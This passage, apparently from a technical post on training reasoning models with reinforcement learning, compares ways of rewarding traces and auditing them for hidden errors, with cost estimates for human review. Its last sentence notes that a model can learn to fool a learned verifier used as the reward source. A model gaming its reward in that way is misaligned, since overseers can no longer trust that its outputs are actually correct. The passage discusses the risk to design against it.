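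Where such an automatic check exists, the best of these arrangements is probably to use error locations to choose restart points, use the check to set the reward, and keep a different verifier out of training to look for hidden errors. That verifier could be a human expert. If the expert examines 300 random traces and finds no hidden errors, the true rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, and at six minutes per trace this takes 30 hours. Setting the rewards by hand would take far longer. Even SRPO's small experiment involved about 6,400 attempts, which would take 640 hours to check at the same pace. Without an automatic check, the reward would have to come largely from a verifier that the model can learn to fool, so it is safer to use the locations only for repair.
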